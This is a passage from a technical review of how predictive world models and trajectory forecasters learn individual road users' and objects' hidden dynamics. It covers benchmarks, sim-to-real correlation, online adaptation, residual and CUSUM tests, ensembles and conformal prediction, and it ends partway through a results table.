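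The experiment also separates a wrong rule from a wrong starting state. A real pendulum takes about 7% longer to complete a swing of 60 degrees than one of 10 degrees. Five of the six generators reproduced this effect after seeing two seconds of earlier motion, but only Wan did so from a single frame. Hunyuan had the second-lowest error of the six on the main test, but when given only one frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, it generated a lamp that never swung. It had learned the rule but failed to infer that the lamp was about to fall. This resembles the Cruise bus collision, where the software applied a correct rule to a wrong estimate of the bus's hidden front section.

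Another intervention shows a weakness in the three-score protocol. The generators also receive the pendulum's length as a number, which always matched the image in training. When Li and colleagues changed only the number, by an amount that should have changed the period by 17%, the period of Wan's lamp changed by just 0.31%. Wan's output depended on the length shown in the image. Supplying the true length as a number would therefore have added no information, and researchers who saw no improvement might have wrongly concluded that Wan couldn't use information about length. A benchmark should therefore supply a wrong value too. If the forecast stays the same, the third score doesn't measure the effect of that parameter.

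Low error doesn't prove that a model has learned the right dynamics. A version of Wan also trained on rocking blocks predicted them with about a fifth less error when it received the true earlier frames. But its blocks still lost less than half the speed they should have each time they hit the floor.

A lamp's length is visible, so these tests don't show whether the generators would infer a hidden property. The same method could test this with two lamps that look identical but have different weights hidden inside. Researchers would show a generator how one lamp swings, shake both lamps in the same new way, and check whether the generator's forecast matches the motion of the lamp it was shown.

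### Do results in simulation carry over to the real world?

Nearly all of these tests use simulators, so a model could pass them and still fail on a real road. The best evidence on how well simulator results predict real performance comes from robotics, where researchers can run the same control software in simulation and on a real robot.

Simulated and real scores sometimes agree very closely. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 across 22 combinations of robot and task, after its developers fitted the simulator to physical measurements. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, with less certain results for opening and closing things. But when *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) ranked nine models in simulation and on real robots, the correlations between the rankings were only 0.18 to 0.58. Real performance fell furthest below simulated performance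 on tasks that involved precise alignment or complex contact. Contact depends heavily on friction and mass, so simulators may be least reliable for some of the properties that this kind of benchmark needs to vary.

A high correlation between simulated and real results doesn't mean that models succeed or fail for the same reasons in both. *X2Real* (2026) found an overall correlation of 0.84, but on one task the robot succeeded by different movements in simulation and in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should check a simulator against paired real trials, because realistic images don't show that its results are reliable. More simulated runs can't replace those trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) combines many simulated runs with a few real ones to estimate real performance, but the simulated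 runs didn't make the estimate more precise when the two agreed poorly.

Realistic data can also change the results even when the hidden rules stay the same. When Zhang and Kasneci filled their simulated databases with values modelled on real ones, their model's score fell from 0.696 to 0.522.

A synthetic benchmark is better at showing that a model has this weakness than at predicting how often it will matter. If half of the test trucks have unusual brakes, the benchmark can measure the extra error for those trucks, but estimating how common they are on real roads requires other data.

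Recorded traffic seldom contains the matched pairs that would avoid these problems, because each scene plays out only once. Researchers would need two trucks that look alike and approach the same way but brake differently, and would need to know which had which brakes. Cameras don't record mass or brake wear, and an eleven-second clip will rarely show a truck braking more than once. Luo and colleagues could easily group clips by their physics in a simulator, but they note that this is difficult with video from uncontrolled settings.

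Controlled recordings could fill part of the gap. Jin and Chou point to an existing dataset of real pushes of objects with different mass distributions. For vehicles, researchers could drive the same closed truck around a test track, once empty and once loaded, and brake from the same speeds each time. They would have to check that the loaded truck didn't sit visibly lower on its suspension, because then a single image would show the difference.

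## Can a model learn the dynamics of the individual in front of it?

The way a truck brakes at one traffic light is evidence of how it will brake at the next. Engineers use the term "system identification" for estimating a system's dynamics from its recorded behaviour, and "online system identification" for doing this while the system is in use. A predictive model can do the same for an individual if it can store what it learns.

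*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proposes one rule for a whole class, with a hidden part that differs between individuals:

T(s′ | s, a, θ)

This is the probability of the next state s′, given the current state s, an action a and a vector θ of latent parameters. For trucks, θ might contain the load and the wear on the brakes. The model assumes that θ stays fixed for each individual, so every observation of a truck is evidence about the same θ. *Hidden Parameter Recurrent State Space Models For Changing Dynamics Scenarios* (2022) assumes only that θ is fixed over a short stretch of motion. Both methods forecast by inferring θ from past behaviour and then applying the shared rule with that θ.

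### Fitting an equation

The most direct way to infer θ is to write down the equation of motion and solve for the unknown. PokeWorld, the simulator that Tan and colleagues introduced in July 2026, suits this method. A robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A gliding object slows down according to

v(t) = v(0) e^(−γt)

where v is its speed and γ is its drag. Suppose an object slows from 0.6 to 0.3 units per second in half a second. Then γ = ln(0.6/0.3)/0.5, or about 1.39, and the object will glide another 0.3/1.39 = 0.22 units before it stops. Drag in PokeWorld varies evenly between 0.5 and 4, so a forecast that used the average of 2.25 would predict only 0.13 units.

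Even with the right equation, an accurate estimate of γ requires enough time between the two measurements. If each speed measurement has a typical error of 5%, the estimate has a typical error of about 0.14. If the measurements are only a twentieth of a second apart, the error is 1.4, which is as large as γ itself.

### Learning to summarise an interaction

A context encoder is a neural network that turns a record of past behaviour into a short vector, which serves as θ. Nobody has to supply an equation. RIFT combines the two approaches by solving for its rule vector and learning the equation.

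In PhysiCalWorld (October 2026), Luo and colleagues grouped recorded episodes by their physics. During training, the encoder compresses a 12-frame clip from one episode into 64 numbers, and the world model uses those numbers to predict a different episode from the same group. The two episodes share their physics but not their paths, so copying the path in the clip would not help. In use, a robot first interacts with the new scene for a few seconds. The encoder runs once on a clip of that interaction, and the world model reuses the resulting 64 numbers for every later forecast in the scene, without changing any weights.

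### Changing the model's weights

A model can also continue training while it is in use. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The robot plans a series of actions with its world model.
2. It carries out the first part of the plan.
3. It compares the predicted result with the observed one, and adjusts the last layers of the model by one step of gradient descent on the five most recent transitions.
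4. It plans again with the adjusted model.

The weights return to their original values at the start of each episode. The adjustment adds only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

This nearly doubled the success rate at pushing blocks of unfamiliar shapes, but the evidence is weaker for dynamics that, unlike shape, aren't visible. When the researchers cut an object's mass to a fifth, success in a maze rose after adjustment from 77.3% to 80.0% with one planner and from 82.0% to 86.7% with another. With 20 times the usual damping, success stayed at 77.3% with the first planner and rose from 76.0% to 78.7% with the second. Each figure comes from 150 attempts, so differences this small could be chance. The unadjusted model also received three frames of history, which Wang and colleagues suggest may already have helped it with the new dynamics.

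The model may also learn less about an individual from these updates than the success rates suggest. In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried nine different actions from the same simulator state. They split the model's error into a part common to all nine actions and a part that depended on the action. For one unfamiliar shape, AdaJEPA's updates cut the squared size of the common part by 54%, but the action-dependent part by only 7%. Adding only the common part of the correction to the original model recovered 91% of the improvement in planning, averaged over this shape and a familiar one.

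Similarly, a model could correct its forecasts for a truck by learning that the truck always stops two metres beyond the predicted point, without learning how its stopping distance changes with pressure on the pedal. The planner could then reach a goal by aiming two metres short, but the correction would be little help in predicting what the truck would do under different braking.

A common correction may not last either. When Niu and colleagues reused the correction from the previous episode, success was 26 percentage points lower than when they fitted a new one. The action-dependent error fell by 18%, but only after the model had learned from 100 episodes. They therefore combined fast updates, which they reset after each episode, with slow updates that they kept. After 100 episodes, this raised success on the unfamiliar shape to 77.3%, compared with 52.0% for AdaJEPA and 24.7% for the original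 model.

### What a few test interactions gain

Luo and colleagues tested PhysiCalWorld on four simulated robot tasks, with 75 attempts at each. The clip has to include contact or motion that depends on the hidden property, though random actions were often enough to produce it. These are the success rates for one of the world models they tested:

| Task | Hidden property | No clip | Clip, learned encoder | Clip, estimated parameters | True parameters |
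|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | Centre of mass | 53.3% | 62.7% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| Move a two-jointed arm | Joint damping | 52.0% | 61.3% | 69.3% | 86.7% |
| Bounce a ball into a cup | Energy lost at the bounce | 44.0% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 86.7% |
| Slide a puck to a target | Mass, friction and air drag | 26.7% | 56.0% | 69.3% | 66.7% |

The gains for the ball and the puck are large. The block and the arm each gained seven successes, which could be luck, although the forecasts also improved on both tasks. The estimated parameters came from a network trained on the true values. That network did better than the encoder on the arm and the puck, so knowing which parameters matter is still an advantage when someone can measure them for training.

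A longer history did not work as well as the clip. With 15 frames instead of three, success with the puck was 24.0%. Each attempt begins before the robot strikes the puck, so the history can't show how this puck slides.

IMPULSE, which Jin and Chou published in October 2026, requires three short test pushes of each block. The system measures how the block started to move after each push and uses the equations of impact to work out which values of the block's hidden properties are plausible. It then passes an eight-number summary to a learned predictor.

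On 512 new blocks, this reduced the error of one-second forecasts by about 12%, and the error in the predicted position by almost half. One push reduced the forecast error by about 8%, and five pushes were no better than three. The extra pushes made the estimates of the hidden properties more accurate, but the predictor improved only about half as much with five pushes as with the true values.

Jin and Chou also gave the predictor the raw measurements from the pushes instead of the eight-number summary. The error fell by about the same amount, 12.5% to 13.0%. Explicit fitting therefore had no clear advantage, even in a favourable setting where the fitted equations were the simulator's own. The equations do make the summary easier for a person to interpret, and they give an uncertainty for each estimate.

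### Recognising an individual or learning a new one

A model that adapts from context may only be picking the closest match from its training. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) calls this environment recognition and distinguishes it from learning a new environment. Like an agent with a fixed list of types, a model limited to recognition can't represent an individual unlike those it was trained on.

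In *Scaling to Adapt* (November 2026), Yan and colleagues tested whether models can do more than recognize rules they saw in training. They trained models on grids with a single hidden rule, then had them predict moves on grids with two rules at once. Accuracy rose from 31.6% with no examples to 69.3% with 256. Because no pair of rules had appeared in training, the models must at least have combined what they knew about single rules.

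In the swap test described earlier, examples of the wrong rule made the model's predictions worse than no examples did. They also made navigation worse. A planner using the model reached its goal in 7.7% of tasks with no examples, 42.3% with examples of the right rule and 2.4% with examples of the wrong one. A self-driving car could make the same kind of error if its tracking software confused two similar vans, and it would do better discarding both vans' histories.

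A model needs a lot of training before it can use examples. The least-trained model was right 30.5% of the time with or without 256 examples, while the most-trained model improved from 34.6% without them to 69.1% with them. But the benefit to navigation peaked at 45.9 percentage points, then fell to 26.6 with further training. Yan and colleagues suspect that the later models had fitted the single rules too closely.

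The model also sometimes predicted the usual behaviour despite seeing examples of an unfamiliar rule. One such rule added a gate that blocked sideways movement. Examples improved overall accuracy but reduced it for moves the gate should have stopped, because the model often predicted that the agent would pass straight through.

### Missing from the observations or missing from the model

A model may fail to learn a parameter because its observations don't contain the evidence, in which case it needs different observations. It needs different training if the evidence is in the observations but doesn't reach its latent state, the internal summary it uses to make forecasts.

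In PokeWorld, Tan and colleagues estimated stiffness both from the raw observations and with a linear probe on the world model's latent state. On clips with a lot of contact, the raw observations gave an R² of 0.78. The latent state gave −0.01, no better than always guessing the average, although the world model had received every reading from the finger's touch sensor. When the same model was also trained to predict future touch readings, the latent state's R² rose to 0.50.

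Stiffness strongly affects the contact force but hardly affects how the object then moves, so a model trained only to predict future observations can lose information about stiffness without making worse predictions. The same could happen to a trajectory predictor trained on short forecasts, if a driver's habits make little difference over the next second.

Drag was hard to estimate from those clips mainly because they contained too little evidence of it. Even estimates from the object's exact positions and velocities reached an R² of only 0.63, because a finger touching the object hides how it slows by itself. Glides reveal drag but not mass, since heavy and light objects in PokeWorld lose speed at the same rate, so mass can be inferred only when something pushes the object.

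A parameter can also be present in the latent state without affecting the forecast correctly. In one of the models, a probe could recover drag from glides almost perfectly, yet the model forecast that objects with more drag would glide further. In another, drag was harder to recover, but the predicted glides shortened by the right amount as drag increased. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so a poor score doesn't prove that the model has lost the parameter. Testing whether a model has learned an individual's dynamics therefore requires checking its forecasts.

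### Learning about a particular road user

The closest equivalent for traffic is Park, Jeong and colleagues' *T4P* (2024). Their predictor gives every road user a token, an adjustable vector. A new cyclist starts with the average token for cyclists. As the cyclist rides, the predictor compares its earlier forecasts with what the cyclist did and updates that token, along with the weights that all road users share. The forecast therefore starts from the class and moves towards the individual as evidence builds, much as in the weighting formula for braking.

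Park and colleagues trained the predictor on one set of traffic recordings and used it on another. Across three such pairs, the updates reduced the average error of its best three-second forecast from 0.96 to 0.42 metres. We can't tell how much of this came from learning about individuals, because the shared weights were also adapting to a new place and new equipment. Giving each cyclist another cyclist's token would help separate the two effects. If the forecasts were just as good, the tokens would contain little about the individual.

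*Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma, 2025) adapts a pedestrian predictor without changing its weights. The system selects example trajectories that resemble both the person's recent path and a first guess at their future path. This adapts the forecast to the scene, which is narrower than "pedestrian" but still a class rather than an individual. A person who walks unlike anyone in the examples would remain hard to predict.

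### Evidence that arrives too late

*T4P* can learn from a forecast only after the forecast period ends. When it forecasts six seconds from two seconds of history, a complete example takes eight seconds to collect, and many road users are in view for less time.

Physical evidence can come just as late. In *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer an object's mass from the motion of the simulated arm holding it. The model's internal vectors for light and heavy objects largely overlapped before the arm lifted the object. They separated only after the lift, too late to help decide how hard to lift. Similarly, the first time a self-driving car sees the truck behind it brake hard, that stop may cause a collision.

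A robot can often get the evidence sooner by acting, and all the gains from PhysiCalWorld and IMPULSE depended on doing so. On a road, this would often be dangerous. A robotaxi can't brake sharply to find out whether the driver behind is paying attention, or move towards a pedestrian to see how quickly they step back. Luo and colleagues suggest that future robots could choose the most revealing actions, but around people those may be the least acceptable. Gentler tests, such as edging forward at a merge, still impose on the other driver and may change how that driver behaves. A vehicle among people often has to wait for ordinary events, such as a red light, to provide the evidence.

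### Individuals that change

PhysiCalWorld assumes that a scene's physics stays constant after the test interaction. That is reasonable for a block's centre of mass, but less so for a driver. Suppose a taxi driver brakes at 6 m/s² at four stops, then hands the taxi to a colleague who brakes at 3 m/s². After the colleague's first stop, the average over all five stops is still 5.4 m/s². From 15 m/s, that average implies a stopping distance of 21 metres, but the taxi will need 37.5 metres. If the class average is 3 m/s², as in the earlier example, a forecast based on class alone would be exactly right.

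A model can limit its errors by using only recent evidence. Lee and colleagues infer the arm's load afresh from the last 240 milliseconds of motion and torque. When they switched the load from 0.1 to 2 kilograms, the model's estimates of the load's effect on the shoulder joint covered 90% of the change within 200 milliseconds. To show the effect of outdated evidence, they forecast the motion of a 3-kilogram load with the vector for a 0.1-kilogram one. The predicted object drifted upwards and ended 25.8 centimetres from its true position.

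*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) detects changes in the latent parameters during an episode and gives the dynamics model a symbol for the current condition. In principle, such a model could keep a long record for each condition instead of discarding all old data.

A window of 240 milliseconds is enough for a robot arm because the load affects the torque at every moment. Brakes affect a car's motion only while the driver applies them, so a window that short would usually contain no evidence about braking. A window long enough to include several stops could also include a change of driver.

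## How can a system tell that a class-based prediction should not be trusted?

When a vehicle can't test how another road user behaves, it needs some other way to recognise that the class is a poor guide to that behaviour. The classifier's confidence is easy to obtain, but it only measures how likely the class is to be correct. A probability of 99.9% for "truck" means that the object is almost certainly a truck, but it doesn't show whether the truck's brakes work properly.

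The classifier's confidence is p(c | history), the first factor in the formula that splits a forecast into class and motion. This failure occurs in the second factor, so more evidence about the class may not improve the forecast. For example, as a self-driving car approaches a car on the hook of a tow truck, its classifier will usually become more certain of "car", but the forecast that the towed car will stay parked is no better than before.

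The model's reported uncertainty about the motion is more relevant, but it comes from the same training as the forecast. In the braking example, the model with the narrow prior reported far too little uncertainty in its estimates, and Zoox's overconfident forecast may have had a similar fault. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes such failures as often silent, because the predicted paths still look plausible and the reported uncertainty doesn't rise.

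### Comparing forecasts with what happened

A system can check its residuals, the differences between its forecasts and what it observes. Suppose a model predicts a truck's position one step ahead with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the truck ends up 0.9 metres beyond the predicted position. Dividing the residual by the standard deviation and squaring gives a score of 3.24. If the model is right and its errors are normally distributed, 95% of scores fall below 3.84, so this residual alone isn't unusual enough to raise an alarm.

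If the next two residuals are also 0.9 metres, the scores add up to 6.48 after two steps, slightly above the 95% threshold of 5.99 for a sum of two, and to 9.72 after three, well above the threshold of 7.81 for a sum of three. Moderate errors that would each stay below the threshold for a single score can therefore be strong evidence together.

These thresholds assume that the errors are independent. If a gust of wind or a badly aligned sensor affects all three measurements, the second and third add less evidence than they seem to. When each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the correct score for three equal residuals is 9.72/(1 + 2ρ). A correlation of about 0.12 is enough to lower the score below the threshold, and a correlation of 0.5 halves it to 4.86.

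Guo and Su found that forecast errors on real roads come in runs, alternating between a low-error mode and a high-error mode even in ordinary traffic. For cars following each other on a highway, the probability of switching was about 0.15 per step, so a mode would last nearly seven steps on average. Three large errors in a row might therefore only mean that the traffic has become harder to predict.

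Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run ten times a second, would flag a perfectly ordinary truck about once every two seconds. A method called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") handles this by adding up evidence over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[g(e_t)/f(e_t)])

Here e_t is the latest residual, f is the distribution of residuals when the model is working, and g is their distribution when it isn't. The system raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, which its designers set according to the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. Suppose f has a mean of 0, g has a mean of 1 metre, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each residual then adds 4e − 2 to the total. Starting from zero, three residuals of 0.9 bring the total to 1.6, 3.2 and then 4.8, which triggers an alarm if the threshold is 4. One residual of 0.9 followed by one of zero returns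 the total to zero.

A fixed error threshold is hard to choose when normal errors vary. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that the high-error mode accounted for 5.9% to 42.3% of errors, depending on the predictor and the dataset. A threshold set for a quiet highway would cause constant alarms in a city centre, but raising it to suit the city would make the detector miss problems on the highway. Their detector therefore estimates the current mode from the latest error and adjusts its threshold to match.

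Their 2026 detector uses pairs of consecutive errors, which also reveal changes in how often the modes switch. With normally distributed errors and the same false alarm rate, it took 17.5 steps to detect a change, compared with 26.9 for the 2025 version. At ten steps a second, a car moving at 15 metres per second would travel 26 metres in 17.5 steps. Guo and Su made altered scenes by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre, which more than doubled the predictors' errors. To catch 95% of these scenes, the detector also had to flag 24% of ordinary scenes on highways and 39% in dense urban traffic. A single driver with unusual habits might be harder to detect.

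The delay is even longer if the detector monitors long forecasts, because it has to wait until each forecast period ends, as *T4P* does. Residuals from short forecasts are available sooner, but a difference in braking may barely affect them.

A residual test also can't identify the cause of an error, because a noisy sensor, a wrong label and worn brakes can all produce large residuals. Running the constant-velocity baseline alongside the class-based predictor can help narrow down the cause. If both have large residuals, the cause may be the measurements or the road user's sudden movements. If only the class-based predictor does, its assumptions about the class are the most likely cause. The pickup towed backwards in Phoenix would probably have produced this second pattern.

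### Testing a hypothesis about an agent

A forecast of an agent's behavior is usually a set of probabilities for its next action, so there may be no distance to measure between the forecast and the outcome. In the earlier example, a robotaxi came to assign a 99.98% probability to a delivery driver being the assertive type, although neither type on its list was correct. It needed to check whether an assertive driver could plausibly have behaved like this one.

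Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test for this. At each step of the interaction, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the agent's latest action to a record of its actions, a.
2. It draws an action from the hypothesis for the same situation and adds it to a simulated record, â.
3. It scores how well each record fits the hypothesis and calculates the average difference between the scores, T(a, â).
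4. It draws many more simulated records, ã, to learn how large this difference usually is when the hypothesis is true.

The p-value is the probability that a simulated record would differ at least as much as the real one:

p = P(|T(ã, â)| ≥ |T(a, â)|)

The algorithm rejects the hypothesis if p falls below a chosen level, such as 0.01. Unlike Bayes' rule, this test can reject even the best type on the list.

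The result depends on the score. The delivery driver gave way in 10 of 20 encounters, and under the assertive type the chance of this was 30% each time. The probability of giving way at least 10 times is then 4.8%, so a score that only counted how often the driver gave way wouldn't reject the hypothesis at the 1% level. But the driver gave way in all ten encounters in which the robotaxi nosed forward, which has a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. A score that takes the robotaxi's actions into account would easily reject the hypothesis.

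Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found the same weakness in simulation. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with the correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. The agents chose actions from randomly generated probabilities that changed at every step. The algorithm was often close to 100% accurate, but a score based only on overall action frequencies detected wrong hypotheses very poorly, because any two such agents eventually had the same frequencies. Combining several scores mostly solved this problem.

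The test was less reliable with agents that adapted to the other player. In the 78 two-player games from Albrecht's earlier work, it usually accepted correct hypotheses but had mixed success in rejecting wrong ones. If a hypothesis is wrong only about situations that never occur, no test of the observed actions can reject it. When one player acted at random, the interactions covered more situations and accuracy improved significantly, though it remained fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks. Similarly, if a robotaxi always waits for the delivery driver, the test cannot reject a hypothesis that is wrong only about what the driver does when the robotaxi doesn't wait.

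### Adjusting confidence in a model of a person

Rejecting a hypothesis is a yes-or-no decision, but a robot near people may need to become cautious by degrees. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used a common model in which people tend to choose the actions that best serve their goal:

P(u | x, β) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′))

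Q(x, u) is the value of action u to a person in position x, and the sum runs over all the actions available. Researchers usually interpret β as the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treated it as the robot's confidence in the model. With a high β, the model predicts that the person will almost certainly take the best action, and with β at zero all actions are equally likely. After each action, the robot updates its belief b about β by Bayes' rule:

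b_new(β) ∝ P(u | x, β) × b_old(β)

Suppose a person can step towards a goal, with a value of 0, or to the left or right, with a value of −1 each. The robot considers only β = 10 (high confidence) and β = 0.05 (low confidence), which it initially treats as equally likely. After five steps towards the goal, the odds are about 206 to 1 in favour of high confidence, and the robot predicts another such step with 99.7% probability. A single step to the left then changes the odds to about 35 to 1 in favour of low confidence, and the probability of a step towards the goal falls to 36%. In practice, Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β and gradually discounted old evidence so that confidence could recover.

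They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same room. One version of the quadcopter adjusted β, and the other two kept it fixed at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal that the quadcopter's model included, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the model didn't include, the adaptive version kept further away from them and also reached its destination faster. When people walked to two goals in the model and then to one outside it, the three versions kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

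These results support adjusting confidence rather than fixing it at either tested value, but both values were extreme, and a fixed value between them might have done better. The people's movements were also recorded, so they couldn't react to the quadcopter.

A low β makes the forecast less certain without making it more accurate. If the person in the example keeps walking left towards an unknown goal, the model with β = 0.05 assigns only a 33% probability to another step left, however many steps the robot has seen. The constant-velocity baseline would predict this walk much better. This kind of confidence estimate can warn the robot that its predictions are unreliable, but the robot needs a different model to learn the person's actual goal.

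*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) estimates β together with the person's goal, so the robot can be confident that someone is heading for one shelf in a shop and unsure how directly they would walk to another. The goals still have to be on a list. The system simulates many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor, so it can update its predictions 125 times a second and follow several people at once. Lu and colleagues report that earlier demonstrations had to use slow robots and no more than two people because prediction took too long.

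### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All these methods detect a problem only after the forecast has gone wrong. Methods that detect distribution shift are meant to warn earlier, by checking whether the input resembles the training data. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would score 50%.

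In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) added a second network to an existing trajectory predictor. The second network takes the first half of a road user's recorded path and predicts the second half, which the system has already observed. The alarm score measures how much the resulting error would change this network's last layer if the network were still training.

On recordings from new cities and new kinds of weather, this method reached an AUROC of 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method. The size of the forecasting error alone reached only 51.0%, barely above chance. This is possibly because people in a new city may drive much like those in the training data, so a scene can be unfamiliar and still be forecast well.

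In a second experiment, which came closer to testing unusual behaviour, De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and tested whether their method could detect them. The AUROC was between 70.3% and 79.2%, but the unfamiliar movements often received lower scores than the familiar ones, the reverse of the first experiment. Using the scores on the road would therefore require knowing in advance whether a high or a low score meant danger.

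### When several models agree

Another popular method is the deep ensemble, which consists of several copies of one model trained from different random starting values. The system treats the spread of their predictions as uncertainty. On the recordings from new cities, two ensembles of five models had AUROCs of 52.1% and 50.9%, barely better than guessing.

The copies learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that an ensemble will show little uncertainty when its members have reached similar solutions, even if their shared prediction is wrong. Five models trained on the same gentle traffic would all learn a narrow prior for braking, so they could agree on a stopping distance that was much too long.

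Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured this effect in a world model that predicts how a T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it. They trained three copies, changed the simulated world partway through a run, and compared the results with identical runs in which nothing changed:

| Change | Error in the predicted position | Disagreement between the copies |
|---|---|---|
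| The floor becomes slippery | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| The pusher starts to grip the block | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| An unexpected shove moves the block | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |
| The lighting changes | No change in the physics | 1.13 times |

On the slippery floor, an alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of runs, compared with 5% when nothing had changed. The ensemble reacted most to the lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion. The residual roughly doubled on the slippery floor, but only after the block had moved.

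Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the models making almost no use of the block's motion. The input includes three frames, enough to show how the block is moving, but when they replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the latest one, the error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. A separate classifier could often detect the slippery floor from the same frames, with an AUROC of 0.77. The world model's training data contained only one level of friction, so predicting that data did not require learning the difference. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help, since none of its members would be using the relevant evidence.

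The three copies were trained only about 5% as much as the published model they were based on, and better-trained copies might disagree by different amounts. But the published model also did not account for the block's motion.

Shift detectors and ensembles can both miss an object that looks familiar but behaves unusually. Let x be what the model observes and y what happens next. Driving in a new city changes p(x), the distribution of inputs, while worn brakes change p(y | x), the distribution of outcomes for a given input. A truck with worn brakes looks normal and approaches at a normal speed, so its x is ordinary and neither method can detect a problem until it brakes.

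Disagreement can still help identify situations that are difficult for the model. Khan and Šiljak found that, in an unchanged world, its rank correlation with their model's error was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and the error in predicted image features when the robot acted much as it had in the training data, but only 0.027 when its actions were random.

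### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction puts a region around each forecast and guarantees how often the true outcome will fall inside, without assuming that the model is accurate. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to road users. The basic method needs a calibration set, a collection of forecasts with known outcomes that the model didn't train on.

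With 99 calibration forecasts and a target of 90%, the system sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that error is 2 metres, it draws a circle of radius 2 metres around each new forecast. A new error is equally likely to fall at any rank among the 99 old ones, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. The argument requires the new case to come from the same source as the calibration set. It can fail in a new city, and Shu and colleagues note that the errors at successive moments of one forecast are also related.

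The guarantee is an average over all cases. If the circles contain the true position for 95% of forecasts about the typical nine-tenths of road users and 45% of forecasts about the rest, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The system meets its target even though its circles miss the true position in more than half of forecasts about the remaining tenth. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proves that a group's coverage stays close to the target if the group's errors are distributed much like everyone else's. This condition is likely to fail for road users who don't behave like their class.

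A natural solution is to calibrate each group separately, as Shu and colleagues do for different traffic scenarios. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) found that, when forecasting changes in patients' brain volume, prediction regions of a single size contained the true value less often for some groups than for others. Using a separate size for each group corrected this.

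Calibrating each group separately requires enough examples of each, with a minimum of nine for a coverage target of 90%. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that a shared region gave too little coverage to 44% of high-risk subgroups. Separate regions failed for 71% of them when calibrated on one part of the data at a time, and in one rare group the region was only a fifth as wide as the shared one. Calibrating the subgroups jointly restored coverage and gave the rare ones wider regions.

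The system also has to recognise the group before it makes the forecast. It can give cyclists and roundabouts their own calibration, but it can't do the same for trucks with worn brakes if they look like any other truck.

Conformal regions are more useful here when the system counts how often each road user falls outside them. If misses are independent, three in a row happen to about one in 8,000 typical road users and one in six of those with 45% coverage. Since the second group makes up a tenth of the total, a road user with three straight misses has about a 99% chance of belonging to it. This evidence is weaker if errors come in runs, as it is for any residual test.

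### Checking agreement against observed behaviour

A world model can also generate several futures for one object, and researchers often trust them more if they agree. In September 2026, Mehta and Baviskar showed in *IMPLY* that the futures can agree perfectly and still describe the wrong object.

In Mehta and Baviskar's simulated scene, a puck hits an object of unknown mass and friction. The world model predicts how far the object would slide after hits at five different speeds. IMPLY searches a simulator for the one combination of mass and friction that best fits all five predictions. The remaining error, called self-disagreement, is small if the predictions could all describe one object. For anchored disagreement, IMPLY repeats the search with two observed pushes of the object included, so the same mass and friction also have to fit what the object did.

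A model's predictions can be consistent with each other and still conflict with an observation of the object. An object that starts sliding at speed v travels v²/(2μg) before it stops, where μ is its coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a model always assumes a typical coefficient of 0.4. It predicts slides of 0.13 metres from 1 metre per second and 0.51 metres from 2 metres per second, and both imply a coefficient of 0.4. But if the real object has already slid 0.25 metres from 1 metre per second, its coefficient must be about 0.2, so no single value fits both the predictions and the observation.

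Mehta and Baviskar built an artificial predictor with this fault. Its self-disagreement was 0.006, almost the same as the 0.005 for a simulator that used the object's true properties, but its anchored disagreement was 0.165, compared with 0.006 for the simulator.

They then adapted a real world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, to the scene and tested it on 300 new objects. In one condition the model received two pushes of the correct object, and in the other it received pushes of a different object:

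| | Correct object's pushes | Another object's pushes |
|---|---|---|
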